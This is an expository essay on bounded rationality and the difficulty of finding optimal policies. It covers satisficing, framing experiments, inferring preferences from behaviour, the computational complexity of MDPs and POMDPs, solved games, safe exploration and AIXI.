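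Chess shows how severe the limit on calculation is, even when the rules are fully known and nothing is left to chance. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force a draw. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* points out that two ideal players who cared only about winning would therefore settle the result before the first move. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each side, have about 10²⁴ legal variations. A computer checking a billion of them per second would need about 30 million years.

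Simon found that he could reduce the search to fewer than 100 variations. The player looks for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, checks the opponent's replies, and tries another move if one of the replies prevents that outcome. The player must be able to recognize a won position, but does not need to rank every position on a scale.

### Satisficing

Simon called this way of choosing *satisficing*. The chooser sets an *aspiration level*, the lowest result that would be good enough, then examines alternatives one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. If good alternatives are easy to find, the aspiration level rises. If they are hard to find, it falls, so the search eventually ends.

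In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house considers $15,000 an acceptable price. To see how much satisficing might cost, suppose the seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. The seller can't go back to an offer after refusing it, and must accept the third if the first two are refused.

| Lowest offer accepted on the first two days | Expected price |
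|---|---|
| $12,000 | $15,000 |
| $15,000 | $16,333 |
| $18,000 | $16,667 |
| $20,000 | $15,000 |

Simon derived the optimal rule for the seller, which is to accept any offer at least as high as the price they can expect by waiting. Here that means holding out for $18,000. Compared with following this rule, settling for $15,000 loses the seller only $333, while insisting on $20,000 loses $1,667.

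To apply the optimal rule, a seller must know the probability of every possible offer on every remaining day. Simon thought that real sellers would instead start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust. He allowed that adjusting aspiration levels this way might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimizing, once the costs of search are included. So he did not claim that people who satisfice always end up worse off.

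Satisficing can also help when a person has no single scale for comparing options. A job seeker who can't say how much extra salary would make up for a bad climate can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets both.

### An exact optimum in a simplified world

Simon distinguished two ways to handle a problem that is too hard to solve. One can simplify the problem until its optimum is computable, or keep more of the real problem and accept a good enough answer. He thought neither was better in general.

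Simon's example of the first came from his work with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth on how a firm should plan production when its sales fluctuate. The full problem was too demanding to compute, so they assumed that every cost was a quadratic function. The best decision rule is then linear, and all the firm needs to know about future sales is their average. This rule is optimal for the assumed costs but at best satisfactory for the real ones.

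The optimizing MDP takes the same approach, replacing discounts that vary from one action to another with a single γ, and it has an exact optimum. Unlike the production model, it has an optimal policy that is also optimal for the true preferences, so an agent that finds this policy loses nothing, but it saves very little work. Simon and his colleagues simplified their problem because they couldn't solve the original, whereas a modeller has to solve the original to write down the rewards of the optimizing MDP. The true recursion has the same states and actions, and only one extra number, Γ(s, a), for each state-action pair. Pitis notes that White had already analysed how standard learning algorithms converge with variable discounts of up to 1.

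The walker with the bad knee shows that the second approach, making a satisfactory choice under the true preferences, can be far better than finding an exact optimum under simplified ones. The walker can jump only once, and the plan with the highest value gives it a utility of −2. If it instead judged plans by their true utility and took the first one it found that was worth at least 45, it would either stay high forever, which is worth 50, or wait at least four steps before jumping, which is worth at least 46.8.

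### What Simon argued and what he observed

Simon's 1955 paper contains very little data. He describes its basis as "casual empiricism" and leaves open how often people use the procedures it describes. Its main empirical claim is that there was no evidence that people perform the classical calculations in complex situations. The figure of fewer than 100 variations in chess comes from his own trials with two positions.

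Simon had better evidence from organizations. In 1934–35 he studied public playgrounds in Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two managers agreed on the aims of the programme but kept arguing over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted money until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. They couldn't, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either use. One manager thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, the other as a place where children played under adult guidance, and each judged spending accordingly.

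In 1958 Simon and DeWitt Dearborn reported a similar pattern among executives who read a description of a company and named its main problem. Sales and accounting executives named a sales problem, and manufacturing executives named a problem of internal organization. Simon and colleagues also followed particular decisions inside firms. In his Nobel lecture, Simon says such studies support bounded rationality over perfect rationality, but calls their methods primitive and says far more research was needed.

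These studies show how people decide, but they don't measure how much people lose by deciding that way. Expected utility theory is about which option a person chooses, and it doesn't require them to calculate anything. *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of brushing one's teeth out of habit, which takes almost no thought and may well be the best thing to do. Simon quotes the economist Gary Becker, who showed that demand curves slope downward under many decision rules, including irrational ones, because a price rise limits what people can buy. Simon concluded that downward-sloping demand isn't evidence that people maximize. By the same reasoning, we can't infer that people choose badly from the fact that they don't calculate.

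Barros argues in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality* that Simon used bounded rationality mainly to criticize the classical theory, and that *procedural rationality*, which concerns how people reach a decision, better captures his positive view.

### The same choice in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, tested two rules that almost every theory of rational choice accepts. *Invariance* means that a preference should not depend on how someone describes the options. *Dominance* means that a person should choose one option over another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one.

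Their first example is a study of treatments for lung cancer by Barbara McNeil and colleagues. One group of respondents read how many of 100 patients would be alive at each stage:

| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 |

Another group read the same statistics stated as deaths, so 90 survivors of surgery became 10 deaths. Radiation was chosen by 18% of the 247 people who read about survival and 44% of the 336 who read about deaths, a difference of 26 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7. The wording affected experienced doctors and business students trained in statistics at least as much as it affected clinic patients.

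The best-known example involves a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second would have a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the first programme. The other version describes the same outcomes in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die, while under the second there would be a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of 155 respondents chose the first programme in this version.

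Random mistakes can't account for a difference of 50 points. About the same share of softmax choosers with fixed ratings of the two programmes would choose the first programme whichever version they read. Tversky and Kahneman explain the result by a shift in the *reference point*, the outcome that people treat as neutral. The same outcomes look like gains when counted as lives saved and like losses when counted as deaths. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains, but they tend to take risks to avoid a loss.

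Both of these experiments compare different groups of people, but a third shows the same individuals being inconsistent. At a medical meeting, 72 physicians considered a 40-year-old man with a tumour who would die within a month unless treatment succeeded. One treatment gave a 20% chance of living about 30 more years, and the other gave a 25% chance of living about 18 more years. The first treatment was chosen by 68% of the physicians. They then considered a tumour with a 25% chance of being treatable. If it was, the first treatment had an 80% chance of giving the patient 30 years, and the second was certain to give him 18.

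The overall chances are the same as before, since 80% of 25% is 20%. But now only 32% chose the first treatment, and 56% of the physicians who had chosen it before switched to the second. Tversky and Kahneman call this the *pseudocertainty effect*, because the second treatment looks certain only if one forgets that the tumour may be untreatable.

### Choosing an option that is worse whatever happens

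In another experiment, 150 people made two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the gamble. Adding up the payoffs of the two most popular choices, and of the two least popular ones, gives:

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
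|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

The second combination is $10 better in either case, yet 73% of people chose the first and only 3% chose the second. When the experimenters showed people the combined options, as in the table, everyone chose the better one. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in a smaller version with real money. Their earlier paper, *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), also reports preference reversals with real and hypothetical payments.

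Dominance can also be hidden within a single choice. In the following pair of lotteries, a person draws a marble from a box:

| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery C | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 3%: lose $15 |
| Lottery D | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |

D is better than C. When their outcomes are matched by size, D pays $45 where C pays $30, and loses $10 where C loses $15. Each of these differences has a 1% chance of mattering, and the other outcomes are the same. But a green marble wins money in C and loses money in D, which makes C look attractive. Of 124 people, 58% chose C, although they knew that one in ten of them would play for real. When another 88 people saw the same lotteries with the outcomes already matched by colour, all of them chose D.

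According to Tversky and Kahneman, people give small probabilities too much weight, so separate chances of 6% and 1% together count for more than a single chance of 7%. This favours C, which has two winning colours.

The mistakes are clear but small. The worse combination of gambles costs $10 when hundreds of dollars are at stake, and choosing C instead of D costs 20 cents on average. The experiments show that people can prefer an option that is worse in every respect, but were not designed to measure how much people lose this way over a lifetime.

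### Are such mistakes inevitable?

Tversky and Kahneman argue that money, experience and market competition correct these errors only under certain conditions, though many economists expected them to make the errors disappear. Money makes people pay attention, but attention doesn't remove an illusion. Learning requires quick and accurate feedback, which managers and politicians seldom get, because the results of their decisions come late and have many causes. At the racetrack, markets correct the odds on which horse will win, but bettors still underestimate how often the favourite will come second or third, even though they are experienced and have money at stake.

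The experiments don't support Pitis's stronger claim that violations of rationality are a "necessary result" of bounded rationality. Every reported violation of dominance disappeared when the experimenters laid out the options more clearly, which respondents could have done themselves with a little arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman also observe that someone who ranked gambles by their average payoff would never violate either rule. Ranking gambles this way ignores risk, which may be unwise, but it takes very little computing power, so a severely limited agent can still be consistent.

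Pitis's claim is more plausible for harder problems. *Bounded Rationality* uses the example of naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from facts that everyone accepts. A ticket that pays $100 if 181 divides 82,717 exactly is therefore worth the same as one that pays $100 for certain, but someone with ten seconds to decide would probably pay less for it. However fast an agent calculates, there is a harder problem of this kind, so a limited agent can't recognize every pair of equivalent descriptions. But it could easily have recognized the pairs in these experiments.

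### Two defences of human choice

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends simple rules of thumb on the grounds of *ecological rationality*, which means judging a rule by how well it works in the environment where people use it. Gigerenzer (2016) argues in *Towards a Rational Theory of Heuristics* that Simon left the theory of bounded rationality unfinished. A complete theory would describe how people actually decide, including in situations where nobody can calculate the optimal action.

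This is a fair criticism of generalizing from the 1986 experiments. Participants were told every option, outcome and probability, which is rare outside a laboratory. A rule that fails on such a problem may still be good for choosing a career or a business partner. But choosing a dominated gamble was still a mistake, because the better option was easy to calculate in that case.

The other defence is *resource-rational analysis*, developed by Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and others. They take into account the effort that thinking takes and study how best to use a limited amount of it. By this standard, some apparent errors are sensible ways to save effort. *Bounded Rationality* explains habits, plans and obedience in this way, since each can lead to good choices without much thought.

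The chapter also applies the idea to a puzzle devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 100 red balls and 200 green or blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet £1,000 on red than on green, but also rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The first preference implies that green is less likely than red, but the second implies that it is more likely. People may choose this way because they like known odds, which they don't have to work out. For such a person, £1,000 won at known odds is a better outcome than £1,000 won at unknown odds, and a utility function that includes this difference fits both choices.

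Solutions of this kind can come too easily, because a theorist who may always add to the description of an outcome can find a utility function to fit almost any behaviour. Adding history to the state can similarly explain away almost any change of mind. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), accept that one might in theory show that many biases were the best use of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. But they consider this extremely hard to do in practice, and they reject its assumption that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

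### Missing the best policy, or having no utility to maximize

A person can have a definite utility function but fail to find the policy that maximizes it, or can make choices that no utility function fits. Pitis's worry is about the first problem. Regret, the value–utility gap and the term "suboptimal policy" all require a utility function that represents the person's true preferences.

The framing experiments are mostly about the second problem. If someone prefers the first disease programme when the question mentions lives saved and the second when it mentions deaths, no utility function over outcomes can represent both preferences, so the person has no optimal choice. When Tversky and Kahneman showed both versions to the same people and pointed out the inconsistency, many still wanted to avoid risk in one version and take it in the other, although they also wanted to be consistent. The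 researchers compare framing effects to visual illusions, which persist even after the viewer has measured the lines. This persistence is evidence against the view that people have consistent underlying preferences which the wording distorts.

The dominance experiments support Pitis better. Any utility function that favours more money ranks the better combination of gambles higher, so 73% of respondents made a suboptimal choice whatever their attitude to risk. But these were single choices with small losses. Nobody followed a policy over many steps or ranked policies by a discounted sum of rewards, so the results don't show how often people would have a preference reversal like the walker's.

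Simon's first three limits match Pitis's worry more closely, since an agent that overlooks alternatives or can't work out their consequences may easily settle on a policy far from the optimum. But Simon supported these limits mainly with arguments and case studies. Tversky and Kahneman ran the controlled experiments, and they mostly measured inconsistency.

### Can behaviour reveal what an imperfect agent wants?

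An observer has to know what someone was trying to achieve before saying that they fell short. Observers usually infer the goal from behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that behaviour alone is not enough to identify it, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into a policy and includes all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) is an explanation of a policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that every reward function is part of some explanation of π. The proof is to let p be the planner that produces π from any reward function.

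For example, suppose a walker always stays on whatever path it is on. Each of these explanations predicts its behaviour perfectly:

| What the walker wants | How it chooses | How to help it |
|---|---|---|
| To be on the low path | It doesn't know it can jump | Show it the way down |
| To stay where it is | Perfectly | Leave it alone |
| To leave the path it is on | It always takes the worst action | Make it jump |
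| Nothing in particular | It stays by reflex | No action helps or harms it |

Watching the walker on other cliffs would not necessarily reveal what the walker wants, because someone with the opposite wants who always took the worst action for satisfying them would behave the same way. To show how badly a helper could do, Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. It implies that whatever policy the helper follows, there is some possible reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

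Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The last three rows of the table add almost nothing to a description of what the walker does, but the first row also has to specify what the walker doesn't know. A preference for simplicity would therefore tend to favour the wrong explanations. It also can't distinguish any explanation from one in which the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it, because reversing both signs takes only a few extra symbols.

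The part about mirror images is proven, given a reasonable choice of programming language, but the claim that sensible explanations of human behaviour are more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. Mindermann and Armstrong support it by noting how much detail a full account of human bias would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine, and a complete planner would have to reproduce such differences.

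Pitis cites this theorem as a reason to impose strong axioms on preferences, but his seven axioms don't remove the ambiguity. If a utility function U satisfies them, so does −U, with the same discounts and the sign of every reward reversed. The observer also needs an assumption about how well the agent pursues its preferences.

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, like a softmax agent. If someone chooses x over y with probability p, the difference between their ratings is then

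Q(x) − Q(y) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

The softmax assumption rules out the mirror image, because a softmax agent chooses the better option more often than the worse one. The assumption works well when people's errors are random, but can fail badly when they are systematic. If we treat each group in the disease problem as a single chooser, it implies that the first programme is better than the second by 0.94/β in one version and worse by 1.27/β in the other.

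Another approach is to build known biases into the planner. Mindermann and Armstrong describe work in which Owain Evans and colleagues infer people's preferences together with specific faults, such as short-sighted planning. A third approach starts with a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to the person's systematic errors.

All of these depend on *normative assumptions*, Mindermann and Armstrong's term for assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or an approximately rational choice. People must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. But in a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

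Calling the choice of lottery C a mistake requires assuming only that people prefer more money to less. But 18% of respondents chose radiation in one version of the cancer study and 44% chose it in the other, and no equally modest assumption is enough to determine which figure better reflects what respondents wanted.

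## How hard is it to find an optimal policy?

The difficulty of finding an optimal policy partly determines whether all agents, not only people, must act suboptimally. Even an agent with a complete model of its environment has to compute a policy from it. Most agents also have to learn the model, and a general-purpose agent has to do both in environments it has never encountered.

### Computing a policy from a full list of states

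Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. For example, if the time grows as the cube of the length, doubling the length multiplies the time by eight.

Efficient methods exist for any finite MDP whose modeller has listed every state. *Value iteration* starts with a value of zero everywhere and then updates all the states in repeated sweeps:

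new V(s) = the highest R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] over all actions a

Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less. In the cliff's optimizing MDP with γ = 0.9, the errors start at 70, 80 and 100, and after 44 sweeps none can exceed 1. The same method works just as fast with the true rewards and variable discounts, because the largest of those discounts is also 0.9.

Extra processors would probably not speed this up much. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, cite a 1987 result by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that the problem is among the hardest that can be solved efficiently. Researchers generally think such problems gain little from parallel computing.

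A deadline can make an optimal policy hard to find even when there are few states, because the best action may depend on how many steps remain. A deadline of 1,000,000 steps takes only seven digits to write, but a full plan specifies an action for each state at each of the million steps. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) proves that computing an optimal policy can take exponential time when the deadline is written in digits like this.

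### When the number of states explodes

Most problems have too many states to list. Suppose a water company has a number of pumps, each either working or broken, and one repair crew. Every extra pump doubles the number of states:

| Pumps | States | One sweep at a billion states per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 300 | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁷³ years |

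Faster computers help very little. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company that sweeps through every state can add about three pumps a year.

However, the number of states exaggerates the difficulty of some problems. If every pump had its own crew and the company cared only about the pumps' total output, it could plan for each pump separately, and planning for 300 pumps would take 300 times as long as planning for one. The shared crew makes the problem hard, because sending it to one pump leaves the others waiting.

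The company can still describe such a problem briefly by writing a small table for each pump, showing the chance that it works tomorrow given a few facts about today. Lusena and colleagues prove that for such compact descriptions, finding a good policy is *EXP-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. This holds even if the policy only has to come within some fixed number of points of the best one. That allowance doesn't help much, because multiplying every reward by a large enough number makes it negligible.

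Similar results hold for board games. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given chess position on an n × n board takes exponential time as n grows. Their theorem does not apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 board, which is a single finite problem that a large enough lookup table would solve.

### When the agent can't see the state

A controller may detect a pump's rattle but not the worn bearing behind it. Researchers model this situation as a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent receives observations instead of the state. Its best action can depend on everything it has observed so far. With two possible sounds per step, there are about a thousand possible histories after 10 steps and a million after 20.

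If the agent acts for a limited number of steps, finding the best policy is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If the agent acts forever, the problem is undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can correctly determine, for every such problem, whether some policy is worth more than a given amount.

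Discounting makes near-optimal policies computable, though it doesn't remove this obstacle. If rewards lie between 0 and 10 and γ = 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps is worth less than 1 in total, so an agent could search all 44-step plans and ignore the rest. The search would eventually finish, although the last step alone has trillions of possible histories.

Lusena and colleagues also consider policies that only have to earn a fixed share of the best value. For agents that act for a limited number of steps, they show that an efficient method that always finds such a policy would imply P = NP or P = PSPACE, depending on how much memory the policy can use. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved efficiently, and NP is the class for which a proof of a "yes" answer can be checked efficiently.

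These results are about guarantees that cover every case. Many POMDPs are easy, and in one well-known maze an agent needs only one bit of memory to act optimally. Lusena and colleagues conclude that designers should stop looking for methods that are both fast and guaranteed, and that testing a method on real problems may be the best way to judge it.

### Which results rest on unproved assumptions?

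P lies inside NP, NP inside PSPACE, and PSPACE inside EXP. As *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) notes, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that P and EXP differ. At least one of these classes must therefore contain harder problems than the one before it, but nobody has proved which one.

| Problem | Difficulty | Assumption needed to rule out an efficient method |
|---|---|---|
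| MDP with listed states, discounted, no deadline | Efficient methods exist | – |
| MDP with listed states and a deadline written in digits | Exponential time | None |
| MDP with a compact description, even approximately | Exponential time | None |
| Chess on an n × n board | Exponential time | None |
| POMDP with few steps, best policy | PSPACE-hard | P ≠ PSPACE |
| POMDP with few steps, good policy without memory | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
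| POMDP without end, exact answer | Undecidable | None |

A proof that P ≠ NP would confirm both assumptions, because it would also imply that P ≠ PSPACE. A proof that P = NP would make some of these problems much easier but leave the other hard ones as hard as before.

AI systems changed much of the surrounding theory in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The complexity theorist Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that none of them brought the P versus NP question closer to an answer.

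Later that month OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. OpenAI's algorithm needs only about 2^(n × log log n / √(log n)) time. The saving is small for realistic sizes. For a million variables, the factor multiplying n in the exponent is about 0.97, ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2.

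Any claim about planning that relied on the hypothesis has lost that support, although it may still be true. The results in the table don't rely on the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for other problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through n cities). The best methods for that problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

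In late November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations that only add and multiply. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls it the most important result in the field so far this year, but says that P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine". A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". OpenAI had just proved a lower bound on the time needed to multiply matrices, and Aaronson had never expected proving such a bound to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

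Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports another of the November results. The matrix proof also implies that any circuit that checks a list of n items for duplicates needs at least n(log n)ᵃ logic gates, for some a above zero. Earlier lower bounds for comparable problems had grown only in proportion to n. Separating P from NP this way would require finding a problem in NP for which the number of gates needed grows faster than any power of n. That is far beyond n(log n)ᵃ, and whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December, but the pace of progress in 2026 makes any forecast unreliable.

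### Hard problems that people have solved

A particular large problem can be solved even if problems of its kind are exponentially hard in general. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a travelling salesman problem with 24,978 places in Sweden. If the problem were written as an MDP, each state would record the current place and every place already visited, and the number of states would have more than 7,500 digits. Keld Helsgaun nevertheless found the shortest tour in March 2003.

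Nobody knew at the time that Helsgaun's tour, with a length of 855,597, was the shortest. By June other researchers had shown that no tour could be more than 69 units shorter, a margin of less than 0.01%. Proving that none was shorter took until May 2004, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. An agent may therefore follow an optimal policy for a long time before anyone can confirm it. A lower limit like the one from June can also show that a policy is very close to optimal before anyone knows the optimum.

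Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and deciding who wins on an n × n board takes exponential time, as in chess. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play on the ordinary board leads to a draw. They had to examine only about one position in five million, because a player needs just one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. The resulting strategy guarantees at least a draw from the opening, but the proof doesn't guarantee the best move in positions that strategy avoids, so a player that relies on it may still have a suboptimal policy.

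In 2015 Michael Bowling, who later co-wrote the paper on the reward hypothesis, and three colleagues came very close to solving two-player limit poker. Against the best possible opponent, their program loses less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand on average. Its policy is suboptimal, but by too little to matter in practice. Someone who exploited it perfectly for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, would play about 61 million hands and expect to win about 61,000 big blinds. If luck typically shifts a single hand by about 5 big blinds, it would shift the total by about 39,000, so even a lifetime of play might not show that the program was beatable.

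Chess is far from solved, but complete tables give perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. In 2021, Rejwana Haque, Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller used the tables for up to five pieces to test Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest programs. It still made some moves that threw away a win or a draw, although looking ahead removed most of these errors. The same test can't be done from the opening position because nobody knows the result of perfect play there.

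Superhuman Go programs are much further from perfect than their results against people suggested. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that beat KataGo, a leading program, in more than 97% of games at superhuman settings. Under the usual scoring there are no draws, so one colour can always force a win, and a perfect player that alternates colours can't lose more than half its games. The attacker would lose to a decent amateur, but it beat KataGo by steering it into a kind of position that rarely came up in ordinary play and that KataGo misjudged. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

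### Learning when the first try can be fatal

All of these programs had the rules of their game built in. An agent that has to learn the rules faces a problem that no amount of computing power can solve. Suppose it must go through one of two doors that look identical. The first leads to a room that gives a reward of 10 per step forever, and the second leads to a pit with no reward and no way out. With γ = 0.9, the first door is worth 100 and the second 0.

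If the agent opens the left door with probability p, its regret is 100(1 − p) when the room is on the left and 100p when it is on the right. These add up to 100, so in one of the two worlds its regret is at least 50. If the agent could climb out of the pit after one step and try the other door, its regret for choosing the wrong door would be only 10.

The example shows that no agent can be *sure* of acting optimally in both worlds. An agent can still act optimally by luck, if it happens to open the right door. The agent lacks information that it can't safely get by experiment, so a sign on the door or a warning from someone who had already been inside would solve the problem.

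A weaker goal is to become optimal eventually. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter define this to mean that, in every computable environment, the gap between an agent's value and the best value it could still achieve from its current position shrinks to zero. They prove that no agent can do this.

To see why, suppose an agent has a decent job next to a locked door. In some possible worlds, the door will one day open onto something much better. If the agent ever stops trying the handle, it may miss the day the door opens. If it keeps trying, it loses some work with each attempt, so its value keeps dropping below the optimum. With a fixed discount, these drops never become smaller.

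Lattimore and Hutter also define a weaker standard, which requires only that the average difference over time shrink to zero. The agent can meet it by trying the handle less and less often, for example at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is only 20 times in the first million steps. They prove that, for some ways of discounting, there is an agent that meets this standard in every deterministic computable environment, but no computer could run that agent.

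An agent can fall into a trap and still meet both standards. In the pit, it gets nothing whatever it does, so its value matches the best it can still achieve. The standards can even encourage recklessness. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021), by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter, proves that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or unable to act. The proof assumes, roughly, that the agent's prospects never become as good as they could possibly be.

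Such an agent always has a reason to try something new, and it can't rule out a better alternative without trying it. If each experiment has a 1% chance of being fatal, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 of them. Much work in reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter instead propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. This agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor, which may be well below the optimum.

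### AIXI

Hutter's *AIXI*, which he first described in 2000, is the best-known attempt to define an ideal agent for unknown environments. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each one a weight that depends on the length ℓ of its shortest program:

weight = 2^(−ℓ)

An environment that takes 10 more bits to describe than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI rules out the programs that conflict with what it has observed, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across those that remain, assuming it will keep choosing actions this way.

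AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other policy has a higher weighted average value over all these environments. This doesn't guarantee that it is optimal in the environment it is actually in. If the programs for the two worlds with doors are equally long, AIXI expects 50 from either door and may well fall into the pit.

The weights also depend on the programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly. For example, the language might have a short program for a world where any action except doing nothing leads to the pit. AIXI may then do nothing forever, because finding out whether it is in that world looks too dangerous. They also showed that for any policy, however foolish, no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in one. AIXI's having this property is a standard defence of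 it, but since every policy has it, it gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

No computer can run AIXI. To work out the weights, it would have to know which programs ever produce the observations it has made, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide in general whether a program will finish. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. With a length limit of 100 bits, about as much information as 12 typed characters, it would have to consider around 10³⁰ programs before each action.

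Genewein, Hutter and colleagues describe "Universal AI" as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. AIXI is useful as that kind of reference point, although it stands outside the world it models, while a real agent is a small part of its world. But AIXI isn't evidence that a real agent could act optimally, since it can't be built and might still make the wrong choice.

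### What a general agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently general agent cannot avoid learning a model of its environment by learning good behaviour directly. Any such agent's policy already contains a model, and someone who can query the agent can extract it.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can see the state and get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent may fail often, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an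 action leads to a particular next state, the error in the extracted estimate of P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Extraction works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever works 30% of the time. The questioner asks the agent to pull it 100 times and achieve either at most k successes or more than k, and to show by its first action which it is aiming for. A perfect agent aims for "more than k" when k is 29 and for "at most k" when k is 30, so the questioner can infer the 30% from the value of k at which the agent switches.

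The bound shows how much a given level of skill requires an agent to know:

| True probability P | Subgoals n | Allowed failure δ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 901 | 0.9 | 0.075 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

An agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate on long enough goals must know its environment well. But the bound on its error is weak for rare events. In the last row, the largest error is almost five times the probability itself, so the agent could be quite good at its goals without knowing that a one-in-a-thousand accident can happen.

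Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that is.

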